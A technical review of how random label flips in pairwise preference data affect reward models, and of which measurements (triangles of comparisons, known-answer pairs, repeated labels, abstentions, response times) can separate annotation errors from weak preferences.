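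Part of the difference may come from step size. When training starts, the gradient on each gap has magnitude 0.5 under the ordinary loss and 0.5/(1 − 2ε) under the corrected loss. At a flip rate of 0.4, the correction therefore initially acts like a fivefold increase in the learning rate. An optimiser that rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, as Adam does, would cancel most of that increase. Chowdhury and colleagues also kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, so their labels had none of the randomness of Bradley–Terry choices before the flips.

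### Random grades and soft choice

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their model for graded labels by replacing some labels at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on HelpSteer2, whose labels have seven grades from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Uniformly random grades act like random answers, so the equivalent flip rate is half the share of labels replaced. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50% and 72.2% with 75%. With only random labels it was 53.2%, close to chance.

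The decline is much slower than in the digit test. With half the labels random, the model kept about three quarters of its lead over chance. But the differences at low noise are hard to interpret, because the drop from 84.3% to 80.4% is about as large as the variation in another test. In that test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one grade, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. Accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear trend, and was highest when every label was moved.

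When an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained without added noise ranked a test pair wrongly, the two scores differed by 3.8 on average and by up to 20. A gap of 20 implies that only about one label in 500 million would contradict the model's ranking, and no human dataset is that consistent. For the graded model, the average gap was 0.5. Part of this improvement may come from scale, since the penalty on large thresholds also keeps the rewards small.

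Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters in a single pass through M comparisons, for values of M from 600 to 300,000. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. With noiseless labels, the largest gain in true reward grew linearly with √(log M), and this fit explained 99% of the variation for both models. With soft choice, where 33.6% of the Bradley–Terry labels disagreed with the true order, the same form of curve still explained 95% of the variation for the smaller model and 96% for the larger.

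With such slow growth, a moderate loss of information would have little effect. If flips at ε = 0.1 acted like dividing M by 1.56, then √(log M) would fall by less than 2% at 300,000 comparisons. At ε = 0.4, dividing M by 25 would reduce it by about 14%. This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues did not test flips at a constant rate. Lopsided pairs also lose more information than these factors imply.

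### Direct measurements of reward margins

Most experiments with added noise report only accuracy or benchmark scores. *APLOT* (2025), for example, compares benchmark results for reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons with 20% label noise. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the learned gaps directly. Wu swapped 0% to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five runs per setting) and Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters, three runs per setting) on the result with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

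The average reward margin, meaning the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, fell steadily as the flip rate rose. According to an S-shaped curve fitted to the results, it halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% at flip rates up to 30%. This matches the theory's prediction that reward gaps shrink well before most rankings change.

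The sizes fit less well. For a single pair, the compressed gap is half the true gap when tanh(Δ/4) = (1 − 2ε) tanh(Δ/2). Writing t for tanh(Δ/4) and using tanh(Δ/2) = 2t/(1 + t²), this becomes

1 − 2ε = (1 + t²)/2.

The right side is never below one half, so every gap has halved by a flip rate of 25%. Small gaps halve just below 25%, and a gap of 4 halves at 10.5%. Errors in the original labels do not change this limit, because each round of flips multiplies the lead by a factor. Gemma's 32.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, is above the limit. DeBERTa's 16.3% would require typical gaps of about 2.7, at which annotators choose the better response 94% of the time. That is implausible for a dataset in which researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of pairs.

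So neither network seems to have reached the population fit. Gemma may have fitted individual labels, which would enlarge its gaps even when the labels are wrong, but Wu's results cannot confirm this. The halving points also depend on the fitted curve.

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from pairs with small margins. Under the logistic loss, however, reversed labels should do more damage on pairs with large margins, and Yu found that pattern in the lunar-landing experiments. The two studies differ in task, method and how they chose which labels to reverse, and neither explains the disagreement.

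To test whether smaller margins affect which responses are selected, Wu used each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. By these scores, the benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%, although every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

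An average margin cannot show whether large gaps shrink more than small ones, which is the theory's most distinctive prediction. The digit test would be a good way to check this, because the true gap of every pair is known, but Nishimori and colleagues reported its accuracy and not its margins.

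## Why comparisons barely separate the flip rate from weak preference

Most corrections for label noise require the flip rate, which can't be determined from comparisons of a single pair of responses. Comparing three responses with one another does determine it in theory, but only if the Bradley–Terry curve is exactly right, and estimating it this way often takes a very large number of labels.

### One pair, two unknowns

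Suppose that 70% of the labels for a pair favour response a. At a flip rate of ε, annotators must have chosen a with probability

p = (0.7 − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

and the log-odds of p give the true gap.

| Assumed flip rate | Annotators choosing a | True gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 100% | unlimited |

The same 70% fits both a mild preference recorded without error and a unanimous preference with 30% of its labels flipped. More labels on the pair make the 70% more precise but can't distinguish between the rows of the table, because every row predicts exactly 70%. The labels determine only the lead of 0.4, which equals (1 − 2ε) tanh(Δ/2), and not the two factors separately. They do imply that the flip rate is at most 30%, the share of labels for b.

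Agreement between annotators has the same ambiguity. If a label favours a with probability p̃, two independent labels for the pair agree with probability p̃² + (1 − p̃)². This equals (1 + m²)/2, where m = 2p̃ − 1 is the lead. Averaged over many pairs, an agreement rate R therefore satisfies

2R − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² × average of tanh²(Δ/2).

In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. If that is the chance that two independent labels match, the right-hand side is 0.42. If every pair had the same gap, that gap would be 1.54 without flips, 2.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 3.26 at 15%. At 17.6%, all experts would have to prefer the same piece in every pair, and recording errors would cause all the disagreement. Each comparison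 took over an hour on average, so careless slips are unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement. That inference relies on how the experts worked, though, and the 71% alone is compatible with any flip rate up to 17.6%.

A higher agreement rate does not settle the matter either. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, estimate 77% agreement between researchers who judged pairs of AI safety research proposals. They reached this figure by having researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and by keeping only labels given with strong confidence. Discussion can correct a misreading, and a confidence filter removes close pairs, so agreement could rise whether errors or weak preferences had been holding it down. (Discussion also makes the labels less independent, which the formula does not allow for.)

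### Three responses do identify the flip rate

Comparisons can separate the flip rate ε from weak preference if the Bradley–Terry model describes annotators exactly. When three responses are all compared with one another and some labels are flipped, the fitted gap between the best and worst responses no longer equals the sum of the two smaller gaps. The size of the discrepancy depends on ε, so ε can be calculated from the comparisons.

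Let A be better than B and B better than C. Write k for 1 − 2ε, and let t₁ and t₂ be tanh(Δ/2) for the pairs A–B and B–C. The three leads are

m_AB = k t₁, m_BC = k t₂, m_AC = k (t₁ + t₂) / (1 + t₁t₂).

The last one uses the addition formula for tanh, since the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. Multiplying it out gives

m_AC + m_AC t₁t₂ = k t₁ + k t₂ = m_AB + m_BC.

Now replace t₁t₂ by m_AB·m_BC / k² and solve for k²:

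(1 − 2ε)² = m_AB · m_BC · m_AC / (m_AB + m_BC − m_AC).

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the labels. For true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, the leads are 0.3697, 0.3697 and 0.6093. The numerator is 0.0833 and the denominator is 0.1301, so the ratio is 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which gives ε = 0.1, the flip rate we started with.

The three label shares here are just enough to determine the three unknowns, two gaps and a flip rate. Comparing four responses in all six pairs gives six shares and only four unknowns, which leaves two shares for testing whether a single flip rate and the logistic curve together fit the data.

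### What the estimate costs

The denominator of the formula is a small difference between larger numbers, so small errors in the shares can change the estimated flip rate a lot. In the example, 80.5% of the A–C labels favour A. If sampling error raised that share by two percentage points, the estimate would fall from 10% to almost zero. An error of two points in the other direction would raise it to 16%.

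To find out how many labels it takes to detect the flips at all, take the excess of the two short compressed gaps over the long one, which is 0.137 in this example and would be zero without flips. With n labels per pair, the squared standard error of the excess is the sum of 1/(n p̃(1 − p̃)) over the three pairs, or about 15.6/n. The excess equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 15.6 / 0.137² ≈ 3,300,

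or roughly 10,000 labels for the whole triangle. A study of that size would still miss the effect about half the time, and raising the chance of detection to 80% takes twice as many.

Detecting the flips is also easier than measuring their rate. With 3,300 labels per pair, the standard error of the estimated flip rate is 0.034, so the interval around a true rate of 10% runs from about 3% to 17%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 39,000 labels per pair.

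The number of labels needed depends strongly on the size of the gaps. For small gaps the excess is of third order, so halving all three gaps divides it by about eight and therefore multiplies the number of labels by nearly 64. The table gives exact values at ε = 0.1.

| True gaps A–B, B–C, A–C | Excess in log-odds | Labels per pair for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.018 | 162,000 |
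| 1, 1, 2 | 0.137 | 3,300 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 0.784 | 150 |
| 4, 4, 8 | 1.90 | 34 |

A developer who compares responses of very different quality could therefore detect flips with few labels, if the model is correct. But preference datasets mostly contain pairs closer in quality, and they rarely repeat a comparison ten times. Pooling can help because every triangle shares the same flip rate. A hundred triangles like the one in the second row, with 33 labels per pair, carry about as much information as one triangle with 3,300 per pair. Pooling fails with only one or two labels per pair, because the log-odds of such small samples are infinite or badly biased.

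### Without cycles there is nothing to detect

Many datasets have no triangles. If the comparison graph is a tree, then for any flip rate up to the smallest minority share on any link, we can invert the compression formula to turn each link's label shares into a reward gap. Adding these gaps along the tree gives rewards that match the label shares on every link exactly, so the likelihood is flat over that range of flip rates.

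In the earlier example with four responses and only three compared pairs, whether A or B ranks first depends entirely on the flip rate, which the labels do not determine. The most lopsided pair has 11.4% of its labels on the minority side, so any flip rate from 0 to just below 11.4% fits without error. That range includes 9%, which puts B first, and the true rate of 10%, which puts A first.

A reward model that is linear in a feature also implies that gaps add up, so features can replace cycles in estimating the flip rate. If one extra unit of clarity adds 1 to the gap, two extra units must add 2, and the triangle formula applies with m_AB = m_BC. But the estimate now depends on the linearity. Suppose there are no flips and clarity has slightly diminishing returns, so that two units add only 1.8. The formula then gives a flip rate of 7%. A neural network that learns its own features can represent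 these diminishing returns and fit the same labels with a flip rate of zero.

### Another response curve can look like flips

The triangle formula also relies on the logistic curve, but annotators' personal biases may not follow a logistic distribution. They could follow a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, or a Cauchy distribution, which would give a few annotators extremely large biases and make the choice probability ½ + arctan(Δ)/π.

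The next table applies the triangle formula to annotators who follow each of these curves. The gap between A and C is always twice the gap between A and B, which equals the gap between B and C. The units are chosen so that 73.1% of annotators prefer the better response when comparing A with B or B with C.

| Curve that annotators follow | Annotators choosing A over C | Estimated flip rate, no flips | Estimated flip rate, true rate 10% |
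|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1% | −4.2% | 6.6% |
| Logistic | 88.1% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Cauchy | 83.7% | 12.1% | 19.7% |

The normal and logistic curves differ by one percentage point on the A–C pair, which is enough to turn a true flip rate of 10% into an estimate of 6.6%. At a true rate of 3.9%, the effect of the flips cancels the difference between the curves, so the labels of Thurstone annotators fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly on this triangle, with gaps of 0.91, 0.91 and 1.82 and no sign of flips. In the third column, annotators with Cauchy biases make no recording errors, but the formula estimates a flip rate of 12%.

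A wrong curve generally implies a different flip rate for each size of triangle, so comparing triangles of different sizes would reveal some of these mistakes, but not all. The function ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) is itself a rising curve, so it could describe how annotators choose even when every choice is recorded correctly. This would happen if one person in ten preferred the worse response however bad it was. Ruling this out requires assuming that choices become unanimous as the gap grows, which comparisons can't confirm.

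We can also describe flips as a mixture of two annotator populations. Since 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ), flipping a tenth of the labels has the same effect as drawing a tenth of them from annotators whose rewards are the exact opposite of everyone else's. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model*, Zhao and Xia proved in 2019 that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not identifiable in general. The triangle formula avoids this result only because it assumes the minority's rewards are the exact opposite of the majority's. We can't rely on that assumption if the data might also include a minority with other tastes.

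One response is to estimate the curve from the data instead of assuming it. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) does this for comparisons with covariates, which are measured quantities that affect the outcome. The covariate values in the data then determine what is identifiable. In the paper's toy example, the only covariate always lies between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2, and differences between items in the range from 0 to 1 are not identifiable, even with more observations in the same two intervals.

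### Economists estimated error rates from the curve

Econometrics met this problem earlier, in surveys with yes-or-no answers. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied a model in which the probability of a recorded "yes" is

α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) F(z),

where α₀ is the chance that a true "no" becomes a "yes", α₁ is the chance of the opposite error, and F is a response curve applied to a weighted sum z of the respondent's characteristics. Setting both error rates to ε and F to the logistic curve gives the formula for flipped comparisons. As Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, explains, fitting this equation by maximum likelihood recovers the error rates along with the weights, provided that α₀ + α₁ is below 1. For symmetric flips, this is the familiar condition that ε is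 below one half. The fit needs no second measurement of the answers, because all the information about errors comes from the shape of F. The correction matters even when errors are rare: in simulations, error rates as low as 2% could cause a large bias in an ordinary fit.

Hausman and colleagues applied the method to a US survey that asked people whether they had changed jobs. Assuming a normal response curve, they estimated error rates of 6% for people who had not changed jobs and 31% for people who had. They then dropped that assumption, estimated the weights using only the ordering of respondents, and fitted the best rising curve to the answers. This gave error rates of 4% and 40%.

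Hausman regards the two sets of results as quite similar and concludes that the simpler method may often be good enough. For someone who wants the error rate itself, the change from 31% to 40% is large, especially as Hausman describes all four rates as very precisely estimated. That precision accounts for sampling error but not for doubt about the curve. Without an assumed curve, the error rate has to be estimated from the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. Few people in a general survey are almost certain to have changed jobs, so the upper end of the curve is probably hard to estimate, and the 40% may be less reliable than it looks.

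*Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification* (Lewbel, 2000) proves that binary choice models with misclassified outcomes are identifiable even when the response curve is unknown and the error rates depend on the covariates in unknown ways. But the result concerns choices with covariates, which bare comparisons between responses lack, and it assumes unlimited data.

*Misclassification In Binary Choice Models*, a US Census Bureau working paper, checked survey answers about food stamps against administrative records. Estimators that correct for misclassification improved the results when their assumptions held, but could make them worse when the assumptions failed. For reward models, this is a reason to treat a flip rate estimated from the curve as one possible explanation of the labels, and to be careful about using it in a correction.

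### Lapse rates and data near the ceiling

Perception researchers have the same difficulty with lapses. Prins found that estimating the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve does not reliably remove the bias. The remaining bias affected both the slope and the threshold, which is the stimulus intensity at which an observer reaches a given level of performance.

Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* illustrates this with a simulated observer who never lapses and completes 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five stimulus intensities. Even at the highest intensity, the expected share of correct answers is only about 87%, so none of the trials come from the region where the curve levels off. The best-fitting combination of parameters has a lapse rate of 6.6%, and taking the most likely value of each parameter separately gives 10%. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6% and 10% are almost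 identical over the tested intensities and diverge only above them, because a steeper slope and a shifted threshold compensate for the extra lapses. After all 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates is only slightly narrower than the range assumed at the start.

For reward models, the equivalent of a very high-intensity stimulus is a pair with a very large reward gap. In a dataset of close pairs, the flip rate and the reward scale can compensate for each other in the same way. Efficient data collection can make this worse. Prins's *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* reports that the bias is a particular risk when an adaptive procedure chooses stimuli without trying to learn about lapses, and that letting the lapse rate vary when the model is fitted afterwards may even increase it. A developer who requests labels mainly where a reward model is uncertain would collect this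 kind of data.

Data near the ceiling are necessary but not always sufficient. Rats and people choosing between two options often make errors even on easy trials, and researchers have usually called these errors lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* fits curves with lapse rates to choices from rats and from a simulated decision process in which evidence builds up to a threshold. According to its title, earlier trials can bias this process in a way that produces apparent lapses. The level at which a curve flattens shows how often easy trials go wrong, but inattention is not the only possible cause.

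### A recent estimate from expert comparisons

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, estimated a flip rate from real comparisons. Researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics chose the diagram they preferred from pairs of diagrams of crystals' electronic structure. The aim was to find materials with flat electronic bands, which can lead to unusual magnetism or superconductivity. The training data contained 3,504 votes on 2,953 pairs, so most pairs had a single vote.

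With so few repeated votes, the shares for individual pairs are almost uninformative. Okabe and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to assign rewards to crystals and then held it fixed. On pairs that the network had not seen in training, they fitted the formula ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), with a free multiplier on the reward gap Δ. They estimated a flip rate of about 5%. They needed unseen pairs because the network fitted its training labels almost perfectly, which makes errors look rarer than they are.

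Re-estimating the scale prevents a network whose rewards are all too large or too small from distorting the estimated flip rate, but the method still assumes that the network's reward gaps are proportional to the experts' true log-odds. It attributes a label to a flip mainly when the label contradicts a large predicted gap. A network that predicts large gaps in the wrong direction for some unfamiliar crystals would therefore raise the estimate even if every expert had voted as intended.

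Okabe and colleagues tested the method on 2,714 comparisons labelled by a numerical score for band flatness, with 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels reversed at random. This is a sensible test of whether the method detects flips. But because the score always ranks a given pair the same way, the reversals were the only source of randomness in the labels. The test therefore avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is telling flips apart from weak preferences.

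They use the 5% to argue that recording errors can't explain why 21% of the votes disagreed with the numerical score. On its own, this comparison is not decisive, since soft choice on close pairs could account for much of the remainder. They have better evidence from a separate set of 200 pairs judged by the same ten experts. If each expert had followed the score with independent errors at a constant rate, two experts with error rates e₁ and e₂ would disagree with each other in a share

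e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

of pairs. Actual disagreement was lower for 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts, which suggests that they shared a criterion missing from the score. Soft choice can lower disagreement too, because experts then make most of their errors on the same difficult pairs. Okabe and colleagues acknowledge that the count alone doesn't establish a shared criterion, and rely on the size of the shortfall after allowing for difficulty.

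### Close pairs and hidden differences

All these methods assume that one error rate applies to every pair. Xing shows how little can be identified without an assumption of that kind. In Xing's attention model, the log-odds of a label are η + βΔ, where Δ is the true reward gap, and both the default tendency η and the attention multiplier β can vary from pair to pair. Any rewards and any values of β can then exactly reproduce any label frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, if η is set to the observed log-odds minus βΔ for each pair. For example, a pair with 70% of its labels for a has log-odds of 0.85. That fits a true gap of 0.85 with full attention (β = 1) and no default, but it also fits a gap of −1, where b is the better response, with full attention and a default of 1.85 in favour of a.

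Ruling out defaults helps determine only the order of the rewards. Any rewards that agree with the majority on every compared pair can still explain the data, because each pair's β can be set to its log-odds divided by its reward gap. A gap of 8.5 with β = 0.1 fits the 70% pair as well as a gap of 0.85 with β = 1. This problem doesn't affect the triangle formula, because a constant flip rate ties the multipliers of all pairs to a single number. If each pair has its own multiplier, every newly compared pair adds an unknown as well as an equation. Xing concludes that a prior over rewards, a larger network or more labels of the same kind can't recover the rewards by themselves.

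The result matters because a nearly even split has two different explanations. Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" when the responses are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" when one is much better but the difference takes effort to see, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle but serious error. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small gap to both. In the hidden case, even finding out which response is better can take many labels. Xing's lower bound for deciding whether the gap is +1 or −1 with a 5% chance of error is 4 labels when β = 1 and 325 when β = 0.1.

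Even if the flip rate ε were known, correcting for symmetric flips would not reveal a difference between two responses when annotators split evenly between them. The correction divides the lead in vote share by 1 − 2ε, so a lead of zero stays zero, however much better one response is.

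## Measurements that can separate error from weak preference

A developer who needs to estimate the flip rate can collect data beyond ordinary comparisons. Annotators can judge pairs with an obvious answer, judge the same pair twice, decline to choose, or rate responses one at a time. Software can also record how long each choice takes. Each of these measurements helps only if an assumption about the annotators holds.

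### Pairs with an obvious answer

The flip rate can be estimated from pairs in which one response answers the prompt and the other is gibberish. Almost everyone prefers the first, so nearly every label for the gibberish is a recording error. At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the share of labels favoring the gibberish exceeds the flip rate by 1.4 percentage points for a reward gap of 4 and by only 0.03 points for a gap of 8. About 900 labels, each of which can come from a different pair, give a standard error of one percentage point. With the triangle formula, the same precision required 39,000 labels on each of three pairs.

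The method assumes that errors are as common on ordinary pairs as on obvious ones. They may be more common on ordinary pairs, because long and similar responses are tiring to read, or because annotators recognise the obvious pairs as a test and take extra care with them. The problem is worse in Xing's case of a hidden difference, because someone who reads only for fluency will reject gibberish every time and still miss a subtle mistake. If the error rate is 5% on obvious pairs but 10% on ordinary ones, correcting with the 5% rate gives a gap of 1.61 instead of 1.95 for an ordinary pair with 80% of its labels for one response.

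Automatic selection makes the test pairs even easier. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) picks test questions from preference datasets where a pretrained reward model is most certain. The model agrees closely with human annotators on those questions, so the answer key is fairly reliable, but the questions are easier than typical pairs. Mistakes in the key also count as annotator errors. If 2% of the key is wrong, a true flip rate of 10% is measured as 11.6%.

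Many studies use attention checks only to remove annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and dropped 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. After such filtering, the error rate on the checks no longer describes the remaining labels.

Pairs of identical responses are another common check, but in a forced choice their labels split evenly at any flip rate.

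### Asking the same person twice

Suppose each annotator has a fixed view of a pair and slips at rate ε, independently each time. Two labels from the same person then differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability

2ε(1 − ε).

If each label is flipped independently with probability ε = 0.1, two labels of the same pair from one person with a fixed preference disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Labels from two different people can also disagree because their views differ. If 70% of all labels favour response a, labels from two different people disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%.

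The 70% of labels favoring a is consistent with any flip rate ε from 0 to 30%, but under this assumption the 18% disagreement rate between repeats determines ε. If D is that disagreement rate, then 1 − 2ε = √(1 − 2D) = 0.8, so ε is 10% and 75% of annotators actually prefer a. D does not depend on how annotators' views are divided, so a developer can pool repeats from many different response pairs. About 580 pairs of repeated labels give an estimate of ε with a standard error of one percentage point.

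Repeated labels from the same person can't separate error from weak preference if people's own choices are random. Suppose everyone chooses response a with probability 75% each time, and label flips with probability ε = 0.1 reduce its share of labels to 70%. Two labels from the same person then disagree 42% of the time, as do labels from two different people. The disagreement rate would also be 42% if everyone chose a with probability 70% and no labels were flipped.

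Repeated labels still give an upper limit on the flip rate ε when annotators mix fixed views with random choice. Let q be the probability that one person chooses a minus the probability that they choose b, before flips. For two independent labels from that person, the probability of agreement minus that of disagreement is (1 − 2ε)²q². Since q² is at most 1, the rate D at which repeats disagree is at least 2ε(1 − ε) for any such mixture. Repeats that disagree 18% of the time therefore rule out any flip rate between 10% and 50%.

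Memory can break this limit. Annotators who remember their first answer may simply give it again, which makes errors look rarer than they are. So does a slip that persists, such as confusing the two keys for a whole session, because it looks like a firm opposite view. (Known-answer pairs would catch that one.)

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If views were fixed and every change were a slip, the flip rates would be 15% and 29% per judgment. A single constant flip rate would not predict this difference, but weak preferences that people partly redecide each time would. However, the groups contain only 46 and 29 comparisons,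 and the difference is about 1.4 standard errors. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may not be reversals.

Annotators can be much more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and rated some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order. For these pairs, every second rating was within one point of the first, so nobody made a large error, such as entering 1 instead of 5, in just one of the two ratings.

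### What an abstain option adds

A forced choice hides another source of random labels, people who have no preference and pick either response. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each kind of feedback can identify when some annotators are like this. They describe a pair by three quantities:

- the average preference μ, which is the lead of a over b;
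- persistent disagreement τ, the variance of this lead from one annotator to another;
- the undecided share α, the probability that an annotator has no strict preference.

They assume that undecided people toss a fair coin when they have to choose. They do not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

Anonymous forced choices identify only μ. If 70% of labels favour a, μ is 0.4, but α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. No statistical test can narrow these ranges, because every allowed combination predicts the same labels. Adding repeats identifies τ, because the disagreement rate between different people minus the disagreement rate between repeats equals τ/2. In the example, these rates are 42% and 18%, so τ is 2 × 0.24 = 0.48. An abstain option identifies α and μ but not τ. Forced choices, repeats and an abstain option together identify all three quantities.

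A constant flip rate ε multiplies μ by 1 − 2ε and τ by (1 − 2ε)², and the rest of the randomness in the labels could come from flips or from people's own inconsistency, so none of the three is itself a flip rate. The table, calculated for this report, gives four explanations of the same 70%.

| Explanation | Same person disagrees | Two people disagree | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
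| 75% firmly prefer a, 25% firmly prefer b, flips at 10% | 18% | 42% | 0% |
| 52% firmly prefer a, 12% firmly prefer b, 36% undecided, no flips | 18% | 42% | 36% |
| Everyone chooses a with probability 70%, no flips | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses a with probability 75%, flips at 10% | 42% | 42% | 0% |

Repeated labels alone cannot distinguish the first two rows, but adding an abstain option does. The last two rows are the same in every column, so even the full set of feedback cannot distinguish a 10% flip rate from slightly weaker preferences.

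Saravanan and colleagues tested their results on 360 simulated comparisons in three equal groups, one with low τ and low α, one with high τ and one with high α. The groups had identical values of μ, and each comparison had 512 anonymous labels. A rule that used only those labels did no better than chance at assigning comparisons to groups. Adding repeats identified the high-τ group, adding an abstain option identified the high-α group, and only using both reliably recovered all three. The simulation drew its data from the model in the theorems, so it can show how much data the method needs but not whether people behave this way. The tests used at most 64 repeats per comparison, while the paper's guarantee that all 360 assignments are right with 95% probability would require about 20,000.

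Human data suggest that disagreement between annotators often reflects indecision. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of the pairs that two annotators judged differently, one declared a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well. However, people differ in when they call a slight preference a tie. Saravanan and colleagues add that an abstention may also be a refusal, or a sign that someone finds the responses incomparable, and that a single button records all of these the same way.

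### Why slow choices suggest small gaps

People usually take longer over close choices. The standard explanation in psychology is the drift–diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favours one side. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a speed v proportional to the difference in reward. The person chooses a when the evidence reaches a boundary at +h, and b when it reaches −h. The smaller the difference in reward, the longer the evidence tends to take to reach a boundary.

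Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with Δ = 2hv, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out. The average time follows in two steps. The evidence ends at +h or −h, so its average final position is h times the lead, h tanh(Δ/2). That position also equals v times the average time, because the noise averages out. Hence

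average time = 2h² tanh(Δ/2) / Δ.

| True gap Δ | Annotators choosing a | Labels favouring a at ε = 0.1 | Average time relative to an even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 0.25 |

Between reward gaps of 4 and 8, the labels hardly change but the response time halves. Response times are therefore most informative where flips have destroyed most of the information in the labels. An error in recording a choice does not change how long the choice took, so the two measurements together can be used to calculate the flip rate. If annotators take 48% as long to judge a pair as they take to judge an evenly matched pair, the gap is 4, and 98.2% of them should choose the better response. If only 88.6% of the labels favour that response, the flip rate is 10%.

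Dividing the lead among the labels by the average response time gives (1 − 2ε)Δ/(2h²). This ratio is proportional to the true reward gap Δ, so it has no ceiling and adds up across pairs. Flips change only its scale. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same linear relation. It proves that a model which sees only binary labels cannot adapt to every possible annotator's rewards, and that response times remove this limitation.

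Echenique and colleagues study anonymous annotators who have different preferences and make one choice each. They weight each label according to its response time and prove that the weighted average approaches the population's average preference, even when the boundary h is unknown. (Label flips would multiply this average by 1 − 2ε.) They estimate h from the response times alone, mainly from the fastest choices. This is a weakness if annotators sometimes press a key by accident, because accidental presses would be among the fastest.

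The method was tested on 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, made by 98 people. With 5,000 of those choices, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is consistent, but it is small because the Bradley–Terry fit was already close.

The largest assumption is that everyone is equally cautious and so uses the same boundary. Reading time is also a problem for language models, because an annotator may spend minutes reading two long responses and only seconds deciding, so length could easily hide the effect of the gap. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets do not record response times, although recording them would cost little.

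### Response times with weaker assumptions

Economists have asked whether response times can entirely replace assumptions about randomness. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the fact that choosing an option most of the time does not prove that it has the higher average utility. In the paper's example, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. They take the gamble only 40% of the time, yet its average utility is slightly higher than that of the certain payment, because they strongly prefer the gamble on the occasions when they choose it.

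Their theorem assumes only that a larger difference in utility at the moment of choice produces a faster response. If people have completed at least as many choices of a as of b by every time t, then the average utility of a is at least as high as that of b. When a has a large majority, this condition can hold even if choices of b are somewhat faster, as long as b is never ahead. Very fast choices of b would suggest a few strong preferences for b, which could outweigh many weak ones for a.

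Constant flips do not affect this test because they multiply the difference between the two counts by 1 − 2ε at every t, which leaves its sign unchanged. For the same reason, the test identifies the better response but not the flip rate. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues need stronger assumptions to infer the size of a preference. If the randomness in utility is symmetric, as in the Bradley–Terry model, response times can also show which of two options is better when people have compared each only with a third.

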